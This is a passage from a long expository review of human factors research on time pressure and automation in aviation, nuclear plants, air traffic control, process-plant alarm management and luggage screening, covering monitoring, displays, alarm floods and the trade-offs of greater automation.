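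These figures can't show how often such problems occur. The working group selected events that involved flight path management, so the table doesn't represent accidents in general. Incident reports are voluntary and written from memory. Accident investigators have more evidence, but often can't establish what the pilots intended.

The observed flights better represent normal work, although pilots may be more careful when someone is watching. PARC/CAST also analyzed more than 2,200 of the observers' written accounts. These covered only flights on which the crew's use of automation had been rated poor, marginal or outstanding, so they are better for comparing weak and strong crews than for describing a typical crew.

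### Areas of vulnerability

Bans below 10,000 feet use altitude as a rough guide to when a crew will be busy or in danger. The Flight Safety Foundation guide proposed a more precise criterion, "areas of vulnerability", which are periods when the aircraft is more likely to leave its intended path or when leaving it would have worse consequences.

| Vulnerability | In the air | On the ground | Other work allowed |
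|---|---|---|---|
| High | Turning, changing speed, starting a climb or descent, within 1,000 feet of leveling off, or close to the ground | Near or crossing a runway, or in a tight space | None, if it can wait |
| Medium | Steady climb or descent, and other flight below 10,000 feet | Other taxiing | Short essential tasks, by the pilot monitoring |
| Low | Straight and level above 10,000 feet | Stopped with the parking brake set | Briefings, paperwork and meals, while one pilot watches the flight path |

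Suppose a crew descending at 1,500 feet per minute must level off at 11,000 feet. They finish reading back a new clearance at 14,000 feet. This is a medium area, so the pilot monitoring can start programming. But the programming takes 85 seconds, and the aircraft will reach 12,000 feet in 80. The pilot should therefore stop programming at 12,000 feet and watch the aircraft level off, which takes about another 40 seconds. The crew can then finish and check the entry in level flight.

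Crews can also create a low area by stopping and setting the brakes, or by asking for a holding pattern. A very short flight may have almost no low areas, so the guide advises arranging charts and checking the destination weather before starting the engines.

Some evidence supports drawing the boundaries this way. The guide's working group examined 188 reports of monitoring errors at one US airline and found that 66 percent of the errors occurred during a climb, descent, approach or landing. The reports don't show how much time pilots spent in these phases, so they can't be used to calculate the risk per minute.

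Vulnerability can also change without warning. One crew was in level flight at 33,000 feet when a flight attendant reported a leaking lavatory. The first officer, who was flying, read out the manual while the captain discussed how to shut off the water. They missed a 60-degree turn and ended up 15 to 20 miles off course. Vulnerability was low when they started the task but became high when the turn was due.

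The guide's rule of thumb is to look at the instruments often enough to catch a deviation before it becomes unmanageable. This is sensible, but the guide doesn't specify how many seconds may pass between looks, so the pilot has to estimate how quickly that could happen.

The FAA has also put more emphasis on monitoring. A November 2013 rule required airlines to include it in their training by March 2019, and required crews to follow their airline's monitoring procedures. In 2022 the FAA published *Flightpath Management*, an advisory document that covers manual flying, automated systems, monitoring, and control of the aircraft's energy (its combination of speed and height). Airlines may comply with the regulations in other ways.

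Under the 2022 guidance, the pilot's main concern is the aircraft's path, whether a person or a computer is steering. PARC/CAST had recommended the same emphasis. Several airlines had told the group that they focused so much on having pilots announce modes that they neglected what the aircraft was doing.

### Checking in advance that there is enough time

Pilots usually have to judge for themselves whether they have time for a task. If a nuclear plant relies on an operator's action, its safety analysis must show beforehand that the operator has time to take it.

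The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 guidance on manual actions during fires distinguishes two standards. An action is feasible if operators can complete it in the time available. It is reliable if they can do so repeatedly under the varying conditions that a real fire might produce. Later guidelines, written with the electricity industry, express the calculation as follows:

time available = time until damage − delay before the first warning

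time required = time to diagnose the problem + time to act

time margin = (time available − time required) ÷ time required

In a hypothetical plant, equipment will be damaged 40 minutes after a pump stops, and the first warning comes after 5 minutes, which leaves the operators 35 minutes to act. If they need 10 minutes to identify the problem and 15 to reach and open a valve, they have 10 minutes to spare, a margin of 40 percent over the 25 minutes required. If smoke forces them to take a route that adds 12 minutes, they need 37 minutes and the action is no longer feasible. The plant would have to automate the action, move the control or find another way to prevent the damage.

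Analysts can time an operator's walk to a valve, but the time needed for diagnosis is harder to predict. Drills are an imperfect guide because the operators know that something is about to go wrong. A time margin that assumed a ten-minute diagnosis would have offered little protection at Three Mile Island, where the operators kept to the wrong explanation for more than two hours.

According to PARC/CAST, US controllers were supposed to issue a change of arrival runway at least 10 miles before the point where the routes to different runways split. At 300 knots, an aircraft covers 10 nautical miles in 120 seconds, about as long as the example route change near Denver took, so the rule can leave little spare time. The group questioned whether 10 miles was enough and whether controllers always followed the rule.

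### What the evidence shows

According to the Flight Safety Foundation's briefing note *Altitude Deviations*, several airlines significantly reduced the number of times their aircraft strayed from an assigned altitude by introducing altitude-awareness programs, which included having pilots announce their intentions and actions. An airline that introduces such a program may also improve its training or equipment at the same time, which could explain part of the reduction.

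But crews often skip the procedures meant to protect them. In a 2010 study cited by the Flight Safety Foundation guide, Dismukes and Berman observed 60 airline flights and recorded between one and 19 deviations from monitoring procedures on each. The most common deviation was a late or missing callout. In 137 of 211 such cases, the pilot announced that 1,000 feet remained before leveling off only after an automatic chime, or not at all.

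Good monitoring is associated with fewer mismanaged errors. In a larger collection of more than 15,000 observations, crews whose monitoring before takeoff was rated poor averaged 2.1 mismanaged errors per flight, compared with 0.7 for crews rated good or outstanding. According to the guide, fatigue or overload could cause both poor monitoring and errors. The same observers also rated the monitoring and recorded the errors, so one judgment may have influenced the other.

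The areas-of-vulnerability method has weaker support than either of these results suggests. Its designers relied on existing airline practice and expert judgment. A stronger test would compare how crews trained in the method and similar crews without that training handle late changes.

**Air traffic control can defeat all four methods.** One operator told PARC/CAST that only one flight in ten went as originally planned and programmed. Controllers often made changes to help, such as offering a shorter route, without realizing how much work this added. Pilots can refuse these changes, but PARC/CAST found that time pressure and a reluctance to question clearances sometimes led to mistakes.

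During descent, approach and landing, air traffic interventions appeared in only 16 percent of the observers' accounts of poorly rated crews, but more than nine in ten of these cases had an adverse outcome. Nearly 60 percent of the outstanding ratings in the same phases also involved an air traffic factor. The outstanding crews typically anticipated changes, knew their modes well and gave fuller briefings than the procedures required, so they had done some of the thinking before a change arrived.

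Procedures also depend on people adapting them. Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish work as people imagine it from work as they do it. A procedure describes imagined work, and because its writers can't anticipate every situation, people fill the gaps by adjusting what they do. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that departing from a procedure can be safer than following it when circumstances are unusual. Managers who respond to every accident by demanding stricter compliance may therefore remove the flexibility that made the system work.

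The 2013 review supports much of this argument. It lists a poor match with the situation, too much detail and too little time among the reasons pilots didn't follow procedures. Some procedures also create time pressure. The Flight Safety Foundation guide gives the example of requiring crews to enter last-minute weight figures while taxiing, when they should be watching where they are going.

But adapting a procedure is different from skipping a check because it rarely turns up an error. PARC/CAST found that crews commonly failed to check flight management entries fully and usually suffered no consequences. Pilots then come to believe the check is unnecessary, even though it matters on the rare flight when an entry is wrong. The outstanding crews adapted mainly by preparing more than the rules required. Their example supports giving pilots room for judgment, but it is weak evidence for letting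 them drop checks when they are busy.

The areas-of-vulnerability method partly answers Hollnagel and Dekker's objection. The guide recommends making the method a policy instead of a fixed procedure, so that crews know which work to postpone but can still decide what a particular situation requires.

### Flying with fewer pilots

A pilot alone in the cockpit has no one there to share the work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of two proposals for flying with one pilot at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would be alone at the controls during cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole trip alone.

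The study, published in 2025, concluded that, with current cockpits, extended minimum-crew operations could not be adequately shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots. The risks it identified included fatigue, a pilot falling ill, the loss of cross-checking, and the drowsiness of a pilot just woken to help. The woken pilot would also lack the understanding of the system's current state that Bainbridge's plant operators arrived early to build. The study left open whether a different cockpit could make such operations safe.

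Studies of normal flights can make the problem look easier than it is. In *From Flying to Monitoring in the Future Flight Deck* (Gao, Xian and colleagues, 2024), 57 Boeing 737 pilots from a Chinese airline completed three approaches in a simulator. They rated their workload on a five-point version of the NASA Task Load Index at 3.54 when flying with a second pilot, 2.93 when monitoring a second pilot, and 2.87 when monitoring the autopilot alone.

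The lone pilots faced no emergency, and the autopilot flew most of the approach. Every pilot also did the solo approach last, when practice might have made it easier. The result is therefore weak evidence about the busiest moments, when a second pilot is most useful. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier NASA assessment that found single-pilot operation acceptable in normal conditions but unacceptable in emergencies, because the workload was too high.

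Automation could take over some of the missing pilot's work. Reitsma's 2025 Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, notes that a lone pilot takes longer to complete checklists and makes worse decisions than a crew of two. Reitsma estimated that a computer could carry out 39 percent of checklist items, and built a checklist that carried out those items on the pilot's command. In an experiment, it shortened completion times by about as much as predicted.

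Pilots using the automated checklist made decisions comparable to those of pilots using the existing one, but both groups made some decisions without fully understanding the hazards or operating rules involved. Reitsma concluded that automation might help both lone pilots and two-pilot crews, but could never fully replace a highly experienced crew member.

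## Displays and alarms for people short of time, 1992 to 2026

Pilots can have the information they need and still be unable to use it in time. In one of Reitsma's experiments, hazardous weather warnings arrived as text that gave the boundaries of the affected area as coordinates. Pilots could not reliably locate the area on the map, so they overlooked options.

People who are short of time need to be able to tell from a display what the system is doing, why, what it will do next, and how long they have left to act. This information covers Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and the time budget.

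### From readings to predictions

Air traffic controllers often tell crews to cross a certain point at a certain altitude. Suppose that the point is 20 nautical miles ahead and the aircraft has 6,000 feet to lose. Its ground speed is 300 knots, and it is descending at 1,200 feet per minute. How much arithmetic the pilot has to do depends on the display:

| What the display shows | What the pilot still has to work out |
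|---|---|
| Raw data: altitude, distance and ground speed | The aircraft will reach the point in four minutes, so it must descend at 1,500 feet per minute |
| A limit: the required rate of descent | Whether the aircraft is meeting it |
| A trend: the actual rate beside the required one | The aircraft will cross the point 1,200 feet too high |
| A prediction: a mark on the map where the aircraft will reach the new altitude, here five miles too late | How to descend faster without exceeding a limit |

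Some airliners already show the prediction as a green arc across the map. Sherry, Polson and Feary (2001), in *Designing User-Interfaces for the Cockpit*, approve of the arc because it directly matches the pilot's task. But the display they describe does not show how close the aircraft is to its energy limits, so pilots who need to descend more steeply must either guess how much drag to add or thrust to remove, or stay well clear of the limits.

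A hurried pilot also needs a display that shows which actions to take. Sherry and colleagues cite an analysis of 102 tasks that pilots perform with the Boeing 777's flight management system. For 74 percent of the tasks, pilots had to memorize a sequence of actions. To fly parallel to the route and 20 miles to its right, for example, a pilot types "R20", but nothing on the screen shows this format. Observers on ordinary flights saw pilots find the format by trial and error.

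### Ecological displays and the view from the side

In 1992 Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out the theory of ecological interface design. An ecological display shows the limits that physics, equipment and rules place on a process, so that a person can see which actions are still possible without working them out from separate readings.

Reitsma applied the idea to airliners. If an electrical failure disables the heating for the windows and airspeed sensors, an icing cloud that the crew could have flown through before becomes dangerous. Reitsma's map colors the cloud amber, along with the part of the planned route that crosses it. A bar on each airport symbol turns amber if the runway is less than 500 meters longer than the aircraft needs to land, for example if the aircraft needs 2,100 meters and the runway has 2,500. The bar turns red if the aircraft would run off the end.

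Below the map, a vertical flight-path display shows the same route from the side, with the terrain underneath. Gray areas mark altitudes that the aircraft can't reach in its current configuration. A crew who want to descend below the icing can see whether they would clear the mountains, which the map at Cali could not show. A third display plots distance against time and shows whether the aircraft can reach an airport while it is open or before the fuel runs out.

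Thirty-two airline pilots tried the displays in four scenarios, with a modern cockpit for comparison. They made better-informed decisions with the new displays and were more actively involved in replanning. Reitsma had also expected them to finish sooner, but their decisions were not necessarily faster. The improvement is therefore more useful to a crew with minutes to spare than to one with only seconds.

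The pilots used the whole set of displays together, so the experiment can't show how much the vertical view contributed. Some pilots relied on the colors alone and avoided an amber area or airport without finding out what was wrong with it. Because they didn't know the reason for the computer's conclusion, they would have had trouble noticing if it was mistaken.

Predictions can also encourage people to attempt too much. Reitsma considered drawing a boundary on the map around every place the aircraft could reach, but left it out because the aircraft could reach the edge only by making one particular set of turns at particular speeds. A pilot who deviated slightly would fall short.

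### Feeling a mode change

Pilots miss mode changes partly because they are looking elsewhere and the visual indications are small, so Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tried signaling the changes by touch.

Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes an experiment with 21 flight instructors in a simulator. A third of the instructors had only the usual visual indications of unexpected changes, a third felt a vibration on the wrist, and a third had both. The instructors with visual indications alone noticed 83 percent of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. The instructors with the vibrating device responded to one event in about two seconds instead of five, and to most others about one second faster.

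Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good vibrations*, report that the vibrations did not interfere with visual tasks the pilots were doing at the same time, and that these tasks did not make the vibrations less effective. However, pilots sometimes missed a vibration while moving a control with the arm that received it. Vibration from the aircraft might also mask the signal. With only seven people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but a benefit is plausible because pilots were hardly using touch to receive information.

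A vibration conveys very little information by itself. In the 5,000-foot climb, it could have alerted the captain to the mode change, but it could not have shown that selecting another mode would remove the altitude limit. Sounds can have the same weakness. In an experiment with simulated radar, markers that appeared with a "pop" helped people detect that an aircraft had changed, but people still had to work out from memory what had changed.

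### A log that helped until people had other work

The most successful of the several aids compared in that radar experiment was Change History Explicit (CHEX), a table beside the radar screen that lists every change to every aircraft, with the time and a short description. Someone who was looking elsewhere when an aircraft turned can find the turn in the table. Selecting a line circles the aircraft on the radar.

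In the early experiments, people only had to detect changes. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues also tested CHEX in a fuller task in *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016). Fifty-one students defended a simulated warship, about half of them with the CHEX table. They classified aircraft as hostile, uncertain or harmless, judged how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and fired missiles at them. They also had to notice when an aircraft that had seemed safe turned hostile. If they didn't act within 15 seconds, the experimenters counted the change as missed.

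Another 39 students used the same simulation but only had to report aircraft that turned hostile. Both groups rated their mental load and time pressure from 1 to 10.

| | Change detection only, without CHEX | Change detection only, with CHEX | Full task, without CHEX | Full task, with CHEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental load | 7.21 | 6.02 | 6.29 | 7.17 |
| Time pressure | 6.20 | 5.07 | 6.43 | 6.83 |
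| Time spent looking at the table | – | 11.5% | – | 2.4% |

When detecting changes was their only task, students using the CHEX table missed fewer changes, responded faster, and reported less mental load and time pressure. In the full task, the benefit disappeared and mental load was significantly higher with CHEX. The small difference in time pressure could have been due to chance. Students missed 14.9 percent of the critical changes with CHEX and 13.2 percent without it, a difference that could also have been due to chance, but significantly more hostile aircraft hit the ship when CHEX was on the screen.

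The ratings can be compared only within each task. Students without CHEX rated simple change detection as more demanding than the full task, which suggests they judged against their own expectations rather than a common standard.

People looked at the table for only 2.4 percent of a four-minute scenario, or about six seconds, yet it still did harm. Vallières and colleagues suggest that merely deciding whether to look at it took effort. The table also gave people a lot to read for little return. Each scenario had 33 changes, about one every seven seconds, and nothing in the table set apart the eight that mattered.

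Students with CHEX were also more likely to look at a critical change and still fail to act on it. A second chance to see a change helps little when people have no attention left to work out what it means. The students might have done better to ignore the table, but they couldn't hide it or turn it off, whereas a pilot can leave an autopilot disengaged if it is too much trouble.

An aid therefore has to fit the attention people have left when they need it, which can only be tested while they have other work to do. Chandra's graphical clearances replaced a long typing task with a short check. CHEX added a table to read without removing any existing work. Vallières and colleagues propose sorting the table so that the most important changes come first. This would reduce the reading, but people would then depend on the computer to rank the changes correctly.

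### Automation that gives its reasons

"Automation transparency" means showing people what an automated system intends, how it reached a decision and how certain it is. This could prevent the problem with Reitsma's amber airports, but it also gives people more to read, so it can help only if a busy person has time to take it in.

In 2016 Julia Wright and colleagues used a simulated military convoy to test how explanations affect people's use of automated advice. A route-planning program suggested changes of route and was right about two-thirds of the time. Participants had to reject the bad suggestions while also watching for threats and communicating with their commanders. One group saw no reasons for the suggestions, another saw the reasons, and a third saw the reasons with more detail. Giving reasons improved performance and made people less likely to accept bad suggestions, but adding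 more detail lowered performance and made people more likely to accept them again.

Joseph Mercado and colleagues got a more favorable result in the same year. Their participants directed several unmanned vehicles and chose between two plans generated by a program, which recommended the wrong one in three of every eight missions. Participants made better choices when the program showed more of its reasoning and uncertainty, and their workload and response time did not increase.

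The two results are compatible if the effect of extra information depends on whether it helps with the decision at hand. A 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency had promising effects on situation awareness and performance, without added workload, when people supervised automation or responded to its proposals. The systems and explanations in these experiments varied widely, so the review is better evidence that transparency can work than that any particular explanation will.

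Claims that an aid adds no workload need some caution, because a small experiment can easily miss an increase. Wang and colleagues tested a vibrating vest that gave the position of hazards but not reasons. People watching drones rated their workload at 5.44 on average with screens alone and 5.79 with screens and the vest. Workload did not differ significantly between the types of display, but the researchers calculated that their study had only a 39 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so a modest increase remains possible.

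The vest's vibrations raised overall awareness ratings with or without the screens, but people rated their understanding significantly higher than with screens alone only when they had both the vest and the screens. The vibrations may have helped people locate a hazard without helping them much to make sense of it.

### Milford Haven

On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales but killed nobody. An electrical storm had disturbed the plant that morning, and the operators tried to keep part of it running when they should have shut it down. A control valve was closed although the control system indicated that it was open. Liquid built up behind the valve and eventually reached a pipe in the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. The pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable material escaped and exploded.

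*Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports that the operators faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

Suppose an operator needs five seconds to read and acknowledge an alarm. The 275 alarms would take one person almost 23 minutes. Even if the two operators had split them evenly, the time ratio would have been about 1.04, and they would have had no time to act on any of them.

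Engineers call this an alarm flood. The alarms at Milford Haven hid the pattern that mattered, a danger already known from Three Mile Island 15 years earlier. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* adds that the control screens did not give the operators the overview of the process they needed. A display that compared the liquid entering a vessel with the liquid leaving it could have contradicted the false valve indication, which fewer alarms alone would not have corrected. Ecological displays are meant to show relationships of this kind.

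### How many alarms a person can handle

Industry bodies later published limits on alarm rates. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects targets from standards and guidance issued between 2013 and 2016, mainly for large plants with a central control room.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, for each operator's console | About 1 | More than 2 |
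| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The average of one alarm in ten minutes comes from an estimate of the work an operator has to do before being ready for the next alarm, which is to assess the situation, correct it and see the process respond. If the two operators at Milford Haven shared the alarms equally, each received alarms at about 125 times this average rate in the last minutes.

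A monthly average can hide a dangerous flood of alarms. A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods, so 275 extra alarms would raise the average by only 0.06 alarms per ten minutes. A five-hour flood would take up 0.7 percent of the month, which is within the 1 percent target. The maximum number of alarms in any ten minutes would reveal the problem. The IChemE Safety Centre similarly notes that operators have little need for alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset.

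Engineers reduce the number of alarms through a review called rationalization, in which they decide whether each alarm should exist and record the reason. They often start with the few that sound most frequently, such as one that a faulty sensor keeps switching on and off. They can test the rest against HSE's principles that every alarm should have a defined response and that the operator should have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse.

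Suppose a tank's level is rising by 1 percentage point per minute and an operator needs 12 minutes to divert the flow. The alarm must sound at 88 percent or lower to prevent an overflow. If the operator is likely to spend 5 minutes on other alarms first, it must sound at 83 percent or lower. An even lower setting would give more time, but the alarm would often go off when nobody needed to act.

Priorities help operators decide which alarm to deal with first. The guidance recommends that about 80 percent of the alarms that go off be low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. In a flood of 200 alarms, about ten would be high priority, and an operator might be able to read that many. Too many high-priority alarms mean either the plant is very unsafe or engineers have assigned the priorities badly. A common mistake is to give the cause of a problem and all its effects a similar priority,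 so the operator can't tell where to start.

### The risk of hiding an alarm

Suppression goes further and stops an alarm from reaching the operator. Engineers can program the system to do this automatically. When a pump stops, for instance, the flow, pressure and level downstream may all fall, and the system can announce the stopped pump while suppressing the three alarms that follow from it. Operators can also temporarily hide, or "shelve", an alarm that has become a nuisance.

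Both methods can hide an alarm that someone needs. If the pump stops while a pipe downstream is leaking, the low-pressure alarm may be the only sign of the leak, and the system will suppress it as an expected effect of the stopped pump. Automatic suppression also depends on accurate sensors. At Milford Haven, a rule that relied on the reported position of the closed valve would have used false information.

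The IChemE Safety Centre suggests working out how the past month's or year's alarms would have looked with the proposed changes in place. This takes little effort and gives an estimate of how many alarms a change would remove. It can also show whether the change would have hidden an alarm that mattered during that period, but not what would happen with a combination of faults that the plant has not yet had.

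A simpler risk of shelving an alarm is that a real fault can develop before the alarm returns. Suppose an operator shelves the tank's high-level alarm for an hour because the sensor keeps triggering it falsely. If the level really starts to rise ten minutes later, the tank will overflow well before the hour is up. The time limit only keeps the operator from forgetting the alarm indefinitely. For an alarm like this one, the plant needs a second sensor, or someone has to check the level another way until the first one works.

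## How much to automate, and when, 1997 to 2026

A plant computer that suppresses expected alarms does part of the operator's job by selecting which alarms the operator sees. The operator still works out what is wrong, chooses a response and carries it out. A designer could also automate any of those steps.

By 1997, Parasuraman, Riley and Sheridan had all described ways automation can reduce efficiency, performance or safety. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes such problems mainly to designers who fix the type and level of automation in advance. Designers have to decide how much of a task to automate and whether that amount should change during use.

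### Stages, levels and degree

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work that a computer can do into four stages. An air traffic controller who has to keep aircraft apart could get help with any of them:

| Stage | What the computer might do |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Highlight aircraft that are flying at the same altitude |
| Analyzing it | Calculate which pairs will pass too close together |
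| Choosing an action | Recommend that one aircraft climb 1,000 feet |
| Acting | Send the instruction to the aircraft |

Each stage can also be automated to different levels. When choosing an action, for example, the computer might list several options, recommend one, go ahead unless the controller objects, or decide without the controller.

Stage and level together give the degree of automation, which is how much of the task the machine does. A system is more automated than another if it works at a higher level in the same stage, or at the same level but reaches a later stage. These rules can't rank every pair of systems. For example, one computer might do all the analysis and leave the choice to the controller, while another does a little analysis and suggests a few actions. There is no unit of measurement for deciding which is more automated.

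### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. The correlation is +1 if the outcome rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no consistent trend.

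| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a takeover | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and somewhat lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance when people had to take over. Wickens and his colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

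The benefit to routine performance is the best supported of these results. Workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four, and the overall trend was not statistically significant. Situation awareness fell in five of 11 experiments and rose in two, one of which was Endsley and Kaber's.

The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues could only record which differences were significant. A takeover that was one second slower could therefore count as much as one that was 20 seconds slower. The analysis indicates the direction of the trade-off, but a designer can't use it to calculate how much slower a takeover will be.

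Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered or analyzed information with automation that also chose an action. In those experiments, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with takeover performance fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions for themselves stay more aware of the situation. They recommend that people stay at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever the consequences of a poor takeover would be serious.

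The recommendation is reasonable, but the figure of −0.90 comes from only two experiments, both by members of the same team. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) offers some separate support from a simulated weapons task. When the computer found and identified the target but people decided whether to fire, they responded faster in a monitoring task than when the computer did everything. This suggests they were paying closer attention, although it doesn't show how well they would have recovered from a failure.

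The failure rate affects whether a higher degree of automation is worthwhile. Suppose, as an invented example, that a higher degree saves an air traffic controller 10 seconds on each conflict between aircraft that the automation handles correctly, and that the slower takeover after each failure does as much harm as losing 990 seconds. If the automation fails once in 100 conflicts, the 99 successes save 990 seconds, which equals the harm from the one failure. If it fails less often, the higher degree is worthwhile. But people may watch a very reliable system less closely, so the harm from each failure can grow as failures become rarer.

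### Nuclear crews who did not fit the pattern

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the same predictions on licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with a computerized procedure system set to one of three degrees of automation.

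Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack model's prediction. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled a failure, and concluded that the model had "little to offer designers" of complex systems.

Jamieson and Skraaning had expected laboratory results to carry over poorly to complex systems. In an earlier exchange they had argued, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree. If so, combining results from simple tasks won't predict what happens in a power station, and researchers should base their principles on studies of realistic work.

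Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They welcomed the use of real operators but objected to almost everything else about the test. Their most important objection was that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system worked as designed. An aid that helps crews deal with faults and doesn't itself break down might well help more at a higher degree of automation.

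They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, in which operators said how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. With SAGAT, operators would have had to report the position itself.

They also point out that the study had eight crews for each order of conditions, which may be too few to reveal a moderate effect, and that it did not measure routine performance. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, as the model predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because measured performance had not changed.

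### Task, expertise or measurement

The best explanation for the missing takeover effect is that the tasks differed. The laboratory experiments tested people who had lost their automation, while the nuclear study tested people who still had it. Automation can help in one situation and hurt in the other without contradiction.

Much of the disagreement about awareness probably comes from how it is measured. A system that leads a crew through a procedure could plausibly teach them which readings matter, and that is useful to know. But they would need different knowledge to continue by hand if the system stopped halfway.

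There is too little evidence to say whether automation affects experts and novices differently. Only three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts. One, on air traffic control, found no effect of automation on any outcome, while another, with pilots, found the trade-off. A good test would give experts and novices the same task and the same measures. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has made this kind of comparison for common control-room tasks. It ran three large experiments on novices, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for degrees of automation.

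Jamieson and Skraaning still have a point when they argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers have defined automation failure so narrowly, or so broadly, that it is unclear which failures can test a prediction. They describe three aviation events that don't fit the narrow definition. Three Mile Island doesn't fit it either, because a valve failed while the automatic systems worked as intended. Control room designers need to know how automation affects a crew in that situation at least as much as they need to know what happens when the automation suddenly stops.

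### Recovering missed conflicts

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) returned to the narrower kind of failure with a much larger sample than usual. In the study, 204 students controlled simulated air traffic in three half-hour sessions. They accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them off as they left, and kept them at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart.

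Half of the students had the higher degree of automation, which resolved conflicts by telling one aircraft to climb 1,000 feet. The other half had automation that only highlighted aircraft flying toward each other at the same altitude. Some of the highlighted pairs would pass safely, so these students had to judge which ones needed action. Both systems dealt correctly with the same 24 of 30 conflicts (80 percent) and missed the other six.

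Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer than those with the lower degree to resolve conflicts that the automation missed. At 510 knots, a typical speed in the simulation, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, or a third of the minimum separation. But the two groups resolved a similar share of these conflicts, with no significant difference between them. Students with the lower degree more often intervened when aircraft were not in conflict, which would disrupt traffic in a real sector.

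The simulation paused every three minutes, and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues tested whether the ratings from shortly before each failure predicted the student's response. For each point that a student's workload rating rose above their own average, the odds of resolving the next conflict the automation missed fell by a factor of 1.75. For each point of fatigue above average, the odds fell by a factor of 1.40.

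If a student normally resolves 80 percent of missed conflicts (odds of 4 to 1), one extra point of workload reduces that to about 70 percent (2.3 to 1), and a second point reduces it to 57 percent (1.3 to 1).

Students were more likely to resolve a missed conflict when they trusted the automation more than they usually did, which is surprising if trust leads people to stop checking. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust had risen because the students had become better at predicting what the automation would do.

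The result may also not replicate. In 2022 the same team ran the higher-automation condition on another 102 students and found that rising trust made recovery slower, that rising fatigue made it faster for people who were not very tired, and that workload made no difference. None of these three results recurred in 2025. The difference in recovery speed between the two degrees of automation agrees with earlier research, so it deserves more confidence than the link with any particular rating.

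### An aid for people in a hurry

Bainbridge inferred from early experiments that automation is most useful when workload is high. If so, an aid that does some of the analysis should help most when people have too little time to do it properly. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested this with 45 novices who looked for guns and knives in 240 X-ray images of bags.

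Participants viewed each image through a small window that they moved with a mouse, which let the experimenters record how much of the bag each participant had searched. One group had 10 seconds for each bag, and the other had 5. For half of the bags, a computer first announced whether it had found a threat. It was right 85 percent of the time, and most of its mistakes were false alarms.

People with 10 seconds took about 6.5 seconds, on average, to clear a harmless bag correctly, so a 5-second limit gives a time ratio of about 1.3. The hurried group searched faster but declared bags harmless after seeing less of them. This group judged 83.7 percent of bags correctly, compared with 90.4 percent for the group with more time.

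The aid did not reduce this loss. Accuracy was slightly lower with it (86.3 percent) than without it (88.3 percent). Judging by the detailed figures, people found about 90 percent of the weapons either way, but wrongly flagged about 17 percent of harmless bags with the aid and 13 percent without it. Their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones did not change significantly. The aid gave many false alarms and seems to have made people more willing to report a threat.

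The aid could not help people who had enough time, because they were already more accurate than it was. People under time pressure were 83.7 percent accurate, slightly below the computer alone, and their sensitivity was well below the computer's. They might have gained by relying on the aid more, but Rieger and colleagues found no sign that time pressure made them do so.

Earlier experiments by Stephen Rice and colleagues had found that people under extreme time pressure did follow a reliable aid more closely, and sometimes performed better as a result. Five seconds may have been too long to force people to depend on the aid. Telling participants how accurate they and the computer were might also have helped, since they had no easy way to know when the computer was more likely to be right.

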